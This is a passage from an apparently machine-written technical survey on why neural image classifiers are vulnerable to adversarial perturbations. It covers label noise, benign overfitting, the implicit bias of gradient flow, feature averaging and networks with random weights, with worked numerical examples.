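A better proof cannot close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal construct a classifier for inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. It fits 1.01ᵈ noisy examples, yet its adversarial error for perturbations shorter than 1/4 tends to zero as d grows. Perturbations this small can rarely move a test input on the sphere to any training point, mislabelled or not. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion.

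Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which makes N smaller. If they varied in k directions, a perturbation four times as large should do the same harm at a noise rate 4ᵏ times lower. In the DenseNet121 results, it did the same harm at a rate seven times lower, so k would be about 1.4. Photographs vary in far more directions than that, so nearby mislabelled images cannot account for most of the measured harm.

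Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the cause is the network's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function that training favours. They illustrate this with data on a line in a plane. To fit one wrong label, a classifier might change its output on only a tiny stretch of the line but on a much wider stretch just above it, making the wrong region T-shaped. An attacker can then push many correctly classified inputs off the line into the bar of the T. For classifiers with wrong regions of this shape, they prove that a number of training examples proportional to 1/η, where η is the share of wrong labels, is enough to cause substantial adversarial error.

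The T is only an illustration, but a small experiment produced something similar. Paleka and Sanyal trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 50 points in three dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped and hardly any variation in the third coordinate. Moving a point by 0.04 along that coordinate changed the network's answer almost everywhere, while moves of the same size within the plane of the data changed it only near the mislabelled points. They conjectured that for a two-layer network, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of neurons.

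Wrong labels may also change which features a network learns. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports on three image classifiers trained on Caltech101 photographs with clean labels and with five levels of random label noise. At higher noise levels, the networks used coarse and fine patterns about equally, whereas a robust classifier would favour the coarse ones.

### Which labels are wrong

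These results assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In the worst case, a poisoner places the wrong labels to expose as many test inputs as possible. Paleka and Sanyal prove that uniform noise at the same rate does at least half as much harm, provided the attack distance doubles and the training set grows by a logarithmic factor.

That factor can be large in practice. Suppose a poisoner makes 80% of test inputs vulnerable by placing 500 wrong labels in a training set of 10,000. With uniform noise at the same 5% rate, the training set must have about 270,000 examples, about 13,500 of them mislabelled, before the formula guarantees half that harm with 99% probability. Random errors do less harm on average because they often land in regions that other errors have already made vulnerable.

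Human errors seem to be less harmful than uniform noise, because people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours. Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which half of the data lie in a few common groups and half in many rare ones. Uniform noise makes every exact fit vulnerable once the training set is large enough to put wrong labels in most of the common groups. If the same number of errors fall only in the rare groups, each error makes few test inputs vulnerable, and a nearly robust exact fit exists.

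They tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) that other researchers had relabelled by majority vote among three human annotators. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. Networks that fitted the human errors were more robust than networks that fitted uniform noise at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, they were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels. The mislabelled images also had higher memorisation scores, which suggests that they were unusual. These scores measure how much a network's ability to classify an image correctly depends on having seen it in training.

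### Benign overfitting under attack

Linear regression shows how fitting noise can be harmless on ordinary inputs and harmful under attack, even when no training point is nearby. The prediction is w·x, so an attack of length α along w changes it by α‖w‖. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, define the standard risk as the mean squared difference between the prediction and the true function, and the adversarial risk as the same quantity under attack. The adversarial risk is at least

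α²‖w‖² + standard risk,

with ‖w‖² averaged over the training labels, and at most twice this sum. They prove that for the shortest w that fits all the training labels, the standard risk can tend to zero while ‖w‖ grows without limit.

For example, suppose that besides the useful signal, each input has p weak coordinates, each with variance 1/p, so their combined length is about 1. If p is much larger than n, the geometry is the same as for coin-flip labels, and fitting label noise of variance σ² adds a vector of squared length about nσ² to w. On a new input, this vector adds only about nσ²/p to the squared error. With n = 1,000, p = 100,000 and σ² = 0.1, that is 0.001. But the vector has length about 10, so an attack of length 0.1 can shift the prediction by about 1, which adds about 1 to the squared error.

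Without noise, the shortest exact fit is a projection of the true weights, so it cannot be longer than they are. The harm in this model therefore comes entirely from fitting noise. Hao and Zhang also show that, under some further conditions, ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors, cannot make both risks small at any penalty strength.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study regression with a smooth true function and Gaussian label noise, and their results cover every fitting method. Under attack, an estimator that fits the training labels exactly has an extra error term, the largest squared noise among the training points within the attack radius of the test input. With n training points in d dimensions, this term stops shrinking with more data once the radius reaches about n^(−1/d). Estimators allowed to miss each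 label by a constant times √(log n) achieve the best possible rate.

More data can therefore make an exact fit less accurate under attack, because more noisy points fall within the attacker's reach. In one of Peng and Yang's simulations, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 raised the adversarial risk of an interpolating method from 1.23 to 2.25 but lowered that of a comparable smoothing method from 0.19 to 0.12.

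They also trained a neural network on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the standard risk rose by 14%. The adversarial risk more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04, for attacks of up to 0.1 on inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. This attack size was above the threshold n^(−1/d), which is about 0.06 here. With seven predictors the threshold is 0.44, and the relative increase was smaller, as the theory predicts. But for a data set like MNIST, the threshold is almost the full range of a pixel, so the theorem hardly applies to small attacks on images.

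Overfitting can also be harmless under attack. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, study two noisy clusters of points and a linear classifier trained on attacked versions of the inputs (adversarial training). They prove that, for moderate perturbations, the classifier can fit the wrong labels and still come close to the lowest possible adversarial error. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends this work to a common type of image network. The outcome depends on the data, the strength of the attack and the training method.

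### Early stopping, adversarial training and clean labels

If fitting wrong labels causes harm, stopping training before the network fits them should help. In the two-digit experiment, the network had learned the correctly labelled examples but not the wrong labels by iteration 20, and it had far fewer adversarial examples then than at iteration 160, when it had fitted everything. In the fuel-economy experiment, the adversarial risk was lowest at epoch 20 and the standard risk at epoch 30, so stopping when the standard risk was lowest would have been slightly too late for robustness.

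Adversarial training also discourages memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. Ordinary training fitted every label, while adversarial training left 997 training examples misclassified, 994 of which had wrong labels. But if they used the standard 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

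A rare but correctly labelled image looks much like a labelling error during training. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend to get such images wrong, along with similar test images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with perturbations of length 1 lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 95.3% to 81.6%.

Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they report that removing them is not enough to make networks robust. Similarly, in the human-label experiment, realistic errors in 9% of labels made little difference to networks that were already fragile. Label noise can therefore be enough to cause adversarial vulnerability, but it is not the only cause.

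Sanyal and colleagues think poor internal representations are another cause. In their noise-free example, small discs of two classes alternate along a staircase. A straight line can separate the classes but has to pass close to some discs, while a boundary that follows the steps leaves more room. The guaranteed difference is tiny, since the theorem shows only that a straight line leaves at least 0.05% of inputs vulnerable.

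Their experiments with more detailed labels give stronger evidence. They trained one network on the 100 specific classes of CIFAR-100 and added up its scores within each broader category, then compared it with a network trained directly on the broad categories. The network trained on specific classes had lower adversarial error at every perturbation size they tested. A similar experiment on ImageNet, with 60 specific classes in 10 categories, also favoured specific labels. The broad labels were just as correct, but training on them did less to make the network learn the differences between, say, breeds of dog.

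## What does training do when the data points are nearly orthogonal?

A wide enough network can fit random labels smoothly, but training may not find such a fit. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training does not find one when the data points are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their inner products are small compared with their squared lengths. The result holds for almost any labels, including labels chosen by coin flip.

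If n training points have length √d and no inner product between two different points is larger than half the squared length, some two-layer ReLU network with n neurons fits every label and withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8 at every training point. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is a perturbation of length 6.9 on inputs of length 55.

The theorem about training has a stricter condition. If p is the largest inner product between two points, ignoring signs, then n can be at most

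(d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

Each class must also contain at least a share c of the points. If gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches a loss low enough that the network classifies every training point correctly, the weights keep growing, but their proportions approach a limit. In that limit, a single perturbation, with its sign set by the class, fools the network at every training point, and its length is at most of order √(d/n)/c. The perturbation is a small multiple of Σyᵢxᵢ, the sum of the training points xᵢ, each multiplied by its label yᵢ of +1 or −1. The attacker subtracts it from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1.

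The direction depends only on the training data, so the same attack works on two-layer networks of any width. This matches observations of real networks, where a single perturbation can often fool a classifier on many images and a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

### Why the trained network is fragile

The proof starts from earlier results by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. They showed that the limit of gradient flow satisfies the first-order conditions of a margin problem: make the sum of the squared weights as small as possible while keeping yᵢN(xᵢ) at 1 or more for every training point, where N is the network's output. (Every optimum meets these conditions, but so can other points, much as a curve can be flat without being at its minimum.)

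Under these conditions, the weight vector of each neuron j is a sum of labelled training points:

wⱼ = vⱼ·Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ.

Here vⱼ is the neuron's output weight, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active at xᵢ and 0 if it is not. The coefficient λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero unless yᵢN(xᵢ) is exactly 1. For a training point of class +1, the argument then has three steps:

1. Near-orthogonality forces yᵢN(xᵢ) to be exactly 1 at every training point, so the attacker has to lower the output by only 2 to move it from 1 to −1.
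2. Subtracting a multiple of Σyᵢxᵢ never raises the input to a neuron with a positive output weight. The neuron's weight vector consists of the same labelled points, and the inner products between different points are too small to cancel the effect.
3. The same move raises the input to every neuron with a negative output weight. A short initial move brings the inactive ones up to their thresholds, and from there their combined effect lowers the output by 2.

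The margin that training maximises here is the network's output relative to the size of its weights, not the distance from a data point to the decision boundary. The two agree for a linear classifier without a bias term but can conflict in a ReLU network, which is why maximising the first can make the network fragile.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d exactly orthogonal points, half of them in each class, and two networks with one neuron per point. In the robust network, neuron j has weight vector 2xⱼ/d and bias −1. In the fragile network, neuron j has weight vector xⱼ/d and no bias. Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 at each training point, but the fragile network has smaller weights, which makes it the better solution to the margin problem.

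In the robust network, a training point activates only its own neuron and is √d/2 away from activating any other. In the fragile network, every training point lies on the thresholds of all the other neurons, so an attacker can activate half of them at once. With d = 3,072, a perturbation of length 2.8 moves the fragile network's output from 1 to −1, while the robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 27.7.

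### The linear version in numbers

The linear classifiers discussed earlier show the same scaling. For n orthogonal points of length √d, the weight vector w = (1/d)·Σyᵢxᵢ gives exactly the right output at each point. Its length is √(n/d), so every point has a margin of √(d/n). For d = 3,072:

| Training points | Margin | Share of the inputs' length (55.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 16 | 29% |
| 48 | 8 | 14% |
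| 192 | 4 | 7.2% |
| 768 | 2 | 3.6% |
| 3,072 | 1 | 1.8% |

The minimum-distance classifier would have a margin of 39 in every row. With 768 points, a step of length 2 along w moves the input by only 0.07 in the direction of each training point. Each of these moves changes the output by 1/768, so together they change it by 1, enough to reach the boundary.

Under the theorem's conditions, training produces a ReLU network with the same √(d/n) scaling as the linear classifier, even though a ReLU network, unlike a linear classifier, could ignore all but one direction near each point.

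Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on data with random labels, in dimensions d from 100 to 1,000 and with up to d^1.5 points, far more than the theorem covers. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still changed the network's classification of every point on the margin. They counted a point as on the margin if its output was within 10% of the smallest, and at least 92% of the training points were. Varying the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

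These networks were close to the theoretical limit because training continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, with a learning rate that kept rising. Ordinary training stops much earlier. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) show how slowly a network can approach its limit, using an example with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. The limit in this example is the most robust boundary, at 0, but for almost every starting point the distance to it shrinks only like 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Theorems about the limit may thus describe ordinary trained networks poorly, whether the limit is fragile or robust.

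### Clusters and averaged features

The 2022 theorem covers only training points and requires fewer of them than there are dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d. All points in a cluster share a label, and the training set can contain many points from each cluster. The paper proves that the network reached in the limit of gradient flow classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but that a perturbation of order √(d/k) along the signed sum of the centres makes it misclassify almost all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of size √d/8.

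This data set contains no label noise, and the network does not need to memorise anything. The network is fragile because it responds to all k cluster directions at once, so the loss of robustness depends on the number of clusters, not the number of examples. With ten clusters, the loss is a factor of about √10, or 3.2.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove that gradient descent from small initial weights takes a finite number of steps to give every neuron of a class in such a network nearly the same weight vector, proportional to the average of that class's cluster centres. Because the proof follows training step by step, it avoids the problem of slow convergence. Its other requirements are severe, since d must be at least of order k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters, ignoring constants. Still, the same averaging appeared in their simulation with ten clusters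 in 3,072 dimensions.

#### More detailed labels

Li and colleagues prove that if each training label names the cluster instead of just the class, gradient descent makes every neuron learn a single cluster centre. Adding up the resulting cluster probabilities within each class gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. This robustness depends on gradient descent as well as the detailed labels. Li and colleagues construct another network that classifies the clusters almost perfectly but still mixes in the average direction and remains fragile.

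They tested the idea by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and the MNIST digits into odd and even. On both data sets, networks trained on all ten classes were more robust on the two-class task than networks trained on only the two groups. This agrees with Sanyal and colleagues' experiments on specific and broad labels, which averaging may explain. The evidence for averaging itself is less direct, because on CIFAR-10 Li and colleagues found it in new final layers added to a pretrained network, not in weights applied to pixels.

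#### A different activation function

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) changes the activation function instead of the labels. Its "polynomial ReLU" raises the usual ReLU output to a power p and rescales it using the length of the weight vector. For inputs of length 1, this multiplies the usual output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the weight vector.

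Min and Vidal assume very small initial weights. Early in training, a ReLU neuron is then pulled equally towards every cluster centre of its class that activates it. With p = 3, each centre's pull is instead proportional to the square of the cosine between that centre and the neuron's weight vector, so a centre with a cosine of 0.6 pulls four times as hard as one with a cosine of 0.3. The imbalance grows as the neuron turns towards the nearer centre, until the neuron aligns with that centre alone.

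For k orthogonal centres of length 1, the averaged classifier fails at perturbations of about 1/√k, or 0.32 for ten clusters, whereas the classifier with one direction per cluster withstands perturbations of almost √2/2, or 0.71. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that no classifier can do better and that gradient flow with p above 2 finds a nearly optimal one if the clusters are tight and the initial weights are small. In a simulation with 20 clusters, training with p = 3 came close to the optimum, while a ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and logistic regression all fell well short of it.

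In 2024, Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and larger values of p also made these networks more robust. The theorem does not explain the improvement, because the neurons did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden layer kept more distinct patterns within each class.

The optimiser may matter too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that gradient descent learns a linear classifier on certain Gaussian clusters, while Adam, a widely used alternative, learns a nonlinear one closer to the best possible. The paper measured robustness to misleading features and changes in the data, but not to adversarial attacks.

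### Directions that the data never use

Training can also leave a network fragile when the data points are not nearly orthogonal. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) assume that the data lie in a linear subspace, leaving ℓ of the d dimensions unused. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training points, which have no component in the unused dimensions. The weights in those dimensions therefore keep their random initial values, which an attacker can exploit.

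With standard initialisation, the network's gradient in the ℓ unused dimensions has length at least √(aℓ/(2d)) with high probability, where a is the share of neurons active at the input. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.47. When inputs have length √d, the output at points on the margin grows only as a power of log d, so a gradient of this size suggests that a perturbation much shorter than the input could change the answer.

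Melamed and colleagues prove that such a perturbation exists when ℓ is at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), where m is the number of neurons in the network. In 3,072 dimensions, this condition allows at most about eight neurons. The bound on the gradient does not require it.

Two simple remedies reduce the gradient in the unused dimensions. One is to reduce the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1/√d to 1/(d√2), which limits the gradient in those dimensions to 1/√d. The other is L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and shrinks the unused ones by a fixed fraction at every step. If that fraction is 0.1%, about 4,400 steps bring the gradient within the same limit for d = 3,072.

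In a test on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights in the first layer made a three-layer network more robust to attacks in the unused dimensions and to unrestricted attacks. They had almost no effect on robustness to attacks within the 32 dimensions. This fits the theory of feature averaging, in which a network starting from small weights still becomes fragile along directions that the data use.

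### Are real images nearly orthogonal?

The 2022 theorem is often summarised as covering about √d random points. For CIFAR-10, that is 55 points, compared with 50,000 training images. With the constants included, the theorem covers even fewer random points. It requires the largest cosine (inner product divided by squared length) between any two of the n points to be below about 1/(3n), and in 3,072 dimensions only about eight random points are likely to meet this condition. Even if the points were exactly orthogonal, the theorem would cover at most 1,024.

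Raw photographs are far from meeting this condition. Pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a positive inner product unless they have no nonzero pixels in common. CIFAR-10 pixels average about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the average image is roughly uniform, the typical cosine between two images is therefore about 0.47²/(0.47² + 0.25²), or 0.78. The condition requires a cosine below 0.17 even when the training set has only two images.

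Subtracting the average image brings image data closer to being orthogonal. In 2024, Min and Vidal plotted the cosines between centred MNIST images and found that two images of the same digit tend to have a large positive cosine, while images of different digits have a small or negative one. The centred data look more like clusters with nearly orthogonal centres than like nearly orthogonal points.

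We can estimate how small the cosines of centred images could be from how the variance is distributed. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 86 directions for 90% in MNIST. The typical inner product is smallest if the variance is spread evenly over those directions. For CIFAR-10, it is then at least 0.9/√98, or 9% of the average squared length, compared with 1.8% for random points in 3,072 dimensions. If every cosine were 0.09, the condition would allow three images.

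The constants in the cluster theorem are also restrictive. For exactly orthogonal centres in 3,072 dimensions, Frei and colleagues' condition allows up to nine clusters if each is very tight, with a radius of about 1 around a centre of length 55. If the clusters are as wide as their centres are long, which the theory permits in higher dimensions, the condition cannot hold in 3,072 dimensions for any number of clusters.

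Vardi and colleagues also prove a version in which only the points on the margin must be nearly orthogonal. This helps little if most points lie on the margin, as they did in the experiments with random labels. Gao and colleagues' objection to the near-orthogonality condition is therefore justified for images. But these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the same fragility appeared in simulations that were far from meeting them.

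*Multi-attacks* (2023) studies single perturbations that push many images towards separately chosen classes. It reports that a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels was easier to attack in this way than one trained on the true labels. This is consistent with a network that adds up many training directions, but the experiment did not test whether that was the cause.

### Labels that only look random

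In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) chose a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image until an existing network assigned it to that class, and used the target as its new label. The labels seem random to a person, who might see a slightly altered dog labelled "ship", but they match the perturbations. A new network trained only on these relabelled images classified about 63% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

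The linear model from earlier in this section shows how this can happen. Take n orthogonal points with true labels yᵢ, and let u be the unit vector along Σyᵢxᵢ, the direction that fools the first classifier. Give each point a random target tᵢ of +1 or −1 and move it a distance ε towards that target, so that it becomes xᵢ + εtᵢu. Then train a second linear classifier on the targets with one gradient step from zero. Its weight vector is proportional to the sum of the new points multiplied by their new labels:

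Σtᵢxᵢ + nεu.

The original images contribute with random signs, but the perturbations all add up in the direction u, because tᵢ·tᵢ = 1. On the original, unperturbed point xᵢ, the second classifier's score is proportional to

tᵢd + yᵢε√(nd).

The second term is larger whenever ε is greater than √(d/n), the first classifier's margin. So if the perturbations are large enough to fool the first classifier, the second one labels every original point correctly. With d = 3,072 and n = 768, the inputs have length 55, and perturbations longer than 2 are enough.

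*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves a related result for two-layer networks trained on orthogonal points. Under mild conditions, a network trained on the perturbed points has the same decision boundary as one trained on the normal points, except in certain regions. The targets in these experiments are independent of the original images but not of the perturbed images used for training, so they do not fit the random-label model.

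## What follows if a classifier's weights or gradients point in random directions?

Training made the networks described so far fragile. Other results involve no training. Some allow any classifier and assume that the noise or the attacker's options are random, while others assume that the network's weights are random.

### Why random noise is weaker than an attack

If an input lies at distance r from a linear classifier's decision boundary, an attacker can reach the boundary with a perturbation of length r by moving the input straight towards it. Random noise in a high dimension d is almost entirely parallel to the boundary. Noise of length T has a component of typical size T/√d along the weight vector, so the noise needs a length of about r√d to reach the boundary. Even at that length, half of all random perturbations point away from the boundary.

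Take a 224-by-224 colour image (d = 150,528, √d ≈ 388) and a margin of 1. The attack has length 1, and the results for random noise are:

| Length of the noise | Share of random perturbations that change the answer |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | about 10⁻³²⁹ |
| 100 | 0.005% |
| 200 | 2.6% |
| 388 | 16% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack of length 1 can change each value by as little as 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. Noise of length 388 typically changes each value by about the full range.

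*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that this factor of √d separates a linear classifier's robustness to random noise from its robustness to adversarial perturbations. Only the noise has to be random, not the weight vector, so the factor is the same for robust and fragile linear classifiers.

In one example from Fawzi and colleagues, the classifier's weight vector is not random. Each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and a small constant a is added to every pixel of the vertical-line images and subtracted from every pixel of the horizontal-line images. No linear classifier can detect the line's orientation, so an accurate one has to rely on brightness. The most robust linear classifier weights all pixels equally and has a margin of a√d, where d is the number of pixels. For 28-by-28 images with a =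 0.0036, this margin is 0.1, whereas the minimum-distance classifier has a margin of about 3.7. Fawzi and colleagues attribute the small margin to the inflexibility of linear classifiers. The factor of √d only determines how much larger random noise has to be than an adversarial perturbation to change the classifier's output.

### Attacks confined to a random subspace

An attacker who can change an input only along m randomly chosen directions can still pick the best combination of them. The projection of the weight vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace has about √(m/d) of the vector's length, so the shortest attack has length about r√(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions, or about 1,505 for the colour image, the attack needs to be only about ten times as long as an unrestricted one.

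Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for linear classifiers and extended it to curved boundaries. If the boundary has a radius of curvature R, then at a distance T from the point of contact it has bent away from a flat surface by about T²/(2R). An attack in the subspace travels r√(d/m), so the bend is about r²d/(2mR). This is small compared with the margin r only if R is much larger than rd/(2m). The theorem requires R to be at least about 5rd/m, which is roughly 500 times the margin for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions. For a single random direction in 150,528 dimensions, it is at least 750,000 times the margin, and the theorem's constants make the real requirement much stricter.

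Fawzi and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on four trained networks, using 1,000 images for each. Even in subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the average attack was only 4% to 10% longer than predicted. They could not measure the boundaries' curvature directly in so many dimensions, but in two-dimensional slices, the boundaries between pairs of classes looked nearly flat. The estimated curvature met the theorem's condition for subspaces with about 0.1% of the dimensions.

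In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues measured how often attacks of a fixed size succeeded against a ResNet50 network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs when each attack could change only a random subset of the 150,528 pixel values. The success rate fell sharply only when the attack could change fewer than about 10% of the values.

They also found a trade-off between the attack's size and the number of dimensions. With a limit on Euclidean length, the success rate depended almost entirely on the limit multiplied by √(m/d). With a limit on the largest single change (L∞), it depended on the limit multiplied by m/d. To reach the same success rate, an attacker restricted to 1% of the values therefore needs a Euclidean limit ten times as large, or an L∞ limit 100 times as large. Smaller networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 followed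 the same pattern.

A linear classifier explains both rules. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the best attack changes every available input value by ε, which shifts the classifier's output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on those values. For a random 1% of the values, this sum is about 1% of the sum over all values. Under a Euclidean limit, the shift is proportional to the length of the weight vector restricted to the available values, which is about 10% of the full length.

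This agreement is good evidence that the networks are nearly linear over the distances in these attacks. It does not show that their gradients resemble random vectors, because choosing the subset at random averages out any pattern in the weights. A subspace that is not chosen at random can behave very differently. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) show in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that an attack's success depends on how well the subspace lines up with the classifier's gradients. If the subspace is perpendicular to the gradient of a linear classifier, no perturbation within it works, however large. If gradients at different inputs share a few main directions, a subspace containing those directions can work much better than a random one of the same size.

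Random subspaces matter in practice because some attackers can query a model but cannot see its gradient. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack called SimBA that succeeded on ImageNet more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates, about 1% of the total. In their own example, a linear classifier receives standard Gaussian inputs of dimension d, and the attacker can perturb them along √d random directions. For d = 150,528, the attacker has 388 directions and the inputs have length 388, and a perturbation of length about 20 changes the classifier's answer for 68% of the inputs on one side of the boundary.

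### Networks with random weights

The clearest explanation of why random networks are fragile comes from Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has k neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/√k)·Σ aⱼψ(wⱼ·x),

where ψ is the activation function, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and each wⱼ is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1. The input x has length √d, and the sign of f(x) is the answer. The argument runs as follows:

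1. Each wⱼ·x is a standard Gaussian number, so each term in the sum has a typical size of about 1 and a random sign. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a sum of about √k, and dividing by √k gives an output of about 1.
2. The gradient is (1/√k)·Σ aⱼψ′(wⱼ·x)wⱼ. It adds up k vectors of length about 1 with random signs, so the same cancellation gives it a length of about 1.
3. The gradient hardly changes over a step of length 1. Such a step changes a typical neuron's input by only about 1/√d. In a wide ReLU network with d = 150,528, fewer than one neuron in a thousand switches on or off.

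The output therefore falls at a nearly constant rate along the gradient, and a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ brings it to zero. For a wide ReLU network, f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ approximately follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so a step of length 2 changes the answer in about 95% of random networks. For the colour image, this step is 0.5% of the input's length.

The network behaves like a linear classifier with random weights. This supports an early hypothesis by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear. Bubeck and colleagues also note that for ReLU networks, a step along Σaⱼwⱼ would work as well as a step along the gradient. This direction does not depend on the input, so a single perturbation, with its sign chosen according to the network's original output, can fool the network on many inputs.

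#### How the theorems became more general

Daniely and Schacham proved the first result of this kind in 2020, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, assuming that every layer is much narrower than the one before it. Their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists, because the weakness comes from the network's weights. Later papers removed most of the restrictions on width.

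*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the single-step attack to deeper networks by showing, layer by layer, that the gradient stays almost constant near the input. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu needed the function to be nearly linear only along the gradient, which allowed them to drop the upper limit on width. Their result settled an open question by showing that extremely wide random networks are not more robust than moderately wide ones.

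Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, uses the fact that rotating the input of a random network has the same effect as drawing new weights for its first layer. A fixed input to a random network therefore behaves like a randomly rotated input to a fixed network. If the network gives each answer on a substantial share of the rotated inputs, isoperimetry implies that nearly every rotated input lies close to one that gets the other answer. An odd activation function, such as tanh, guarantees an even split because reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output.

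| Source | Activation | Depth | Width | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* | ReLU | Constant | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Smooth | Two layers | Less than exponential in d | One gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | Two layers | Between about d·log²d and exp(d^0.24) | One gradient step |
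| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | Constant | No exponential gap between layers | One gradient step |
| *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* | Almost any continuous function | Constant | Any, if it grows with d | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Odd | Any | Any | Existence only |
| Daniely | ReLU | Constant | Channels grow faster than the logarithm of the input size | Existence only |

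Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function if its depth grows as a sufficiently high power of the input dimension d. Such a network has no adversarial examples because its answer hardly ever changes, but Montanari and Wu point out that this also makes it useless as a classifier. Isoperimetry implies that a very deep network still has adversarial examples if it gives each answer on a fixed share of Gaussian or spherical inputs, although a single gradient step may not find them.

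These theorems describe what happens as networks grow, and some of their explicit conditions require networks far larger than real ones. Bartlett and colleagues' proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ·log w)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, w is the largest width and C is a constant. With one hidden layer and C = 1, this is more than 10⁷⁸⁰ neurons. Bartlett and colleagues did not try to make this number small, but the calculation for two layers suggests that the effect appears at ordinary sizes.

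In Daniely's theorem, d is the number of channels at each position of the input. A colour photograph has only three (red, green and blue), so the theorem gives no useful limit for a convolutional network that takes raw photographs. For a fully connected network, d is the full input dimension, 150,528, and the theorem for odd activations guarantees that, with 95% probability, a perturbation of 2.8% of the input's length changes the answer.

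### Do trained networks behave like random ones?

Training changes the quantity on which these results depend. For a ReLU network without bias terms, the output is exactly the inner product of the input and the gradient. If the network is nearly linear around the input, its margin is therefore about

‖x‖·|cos α|,

where α is the angle between the input and the gradient. A random gradient has a cosine of about 1/√d, which gives a margin of about 1 for an input of length √d. But training can turn the gradient towards the inputs. In 150,528 dimensions, a cosine of just 0.1 would raise the margin from 1 to 39. The theorems about random weights do not limit how large the cosine can become, so they cannot show that a trained network is fragile.

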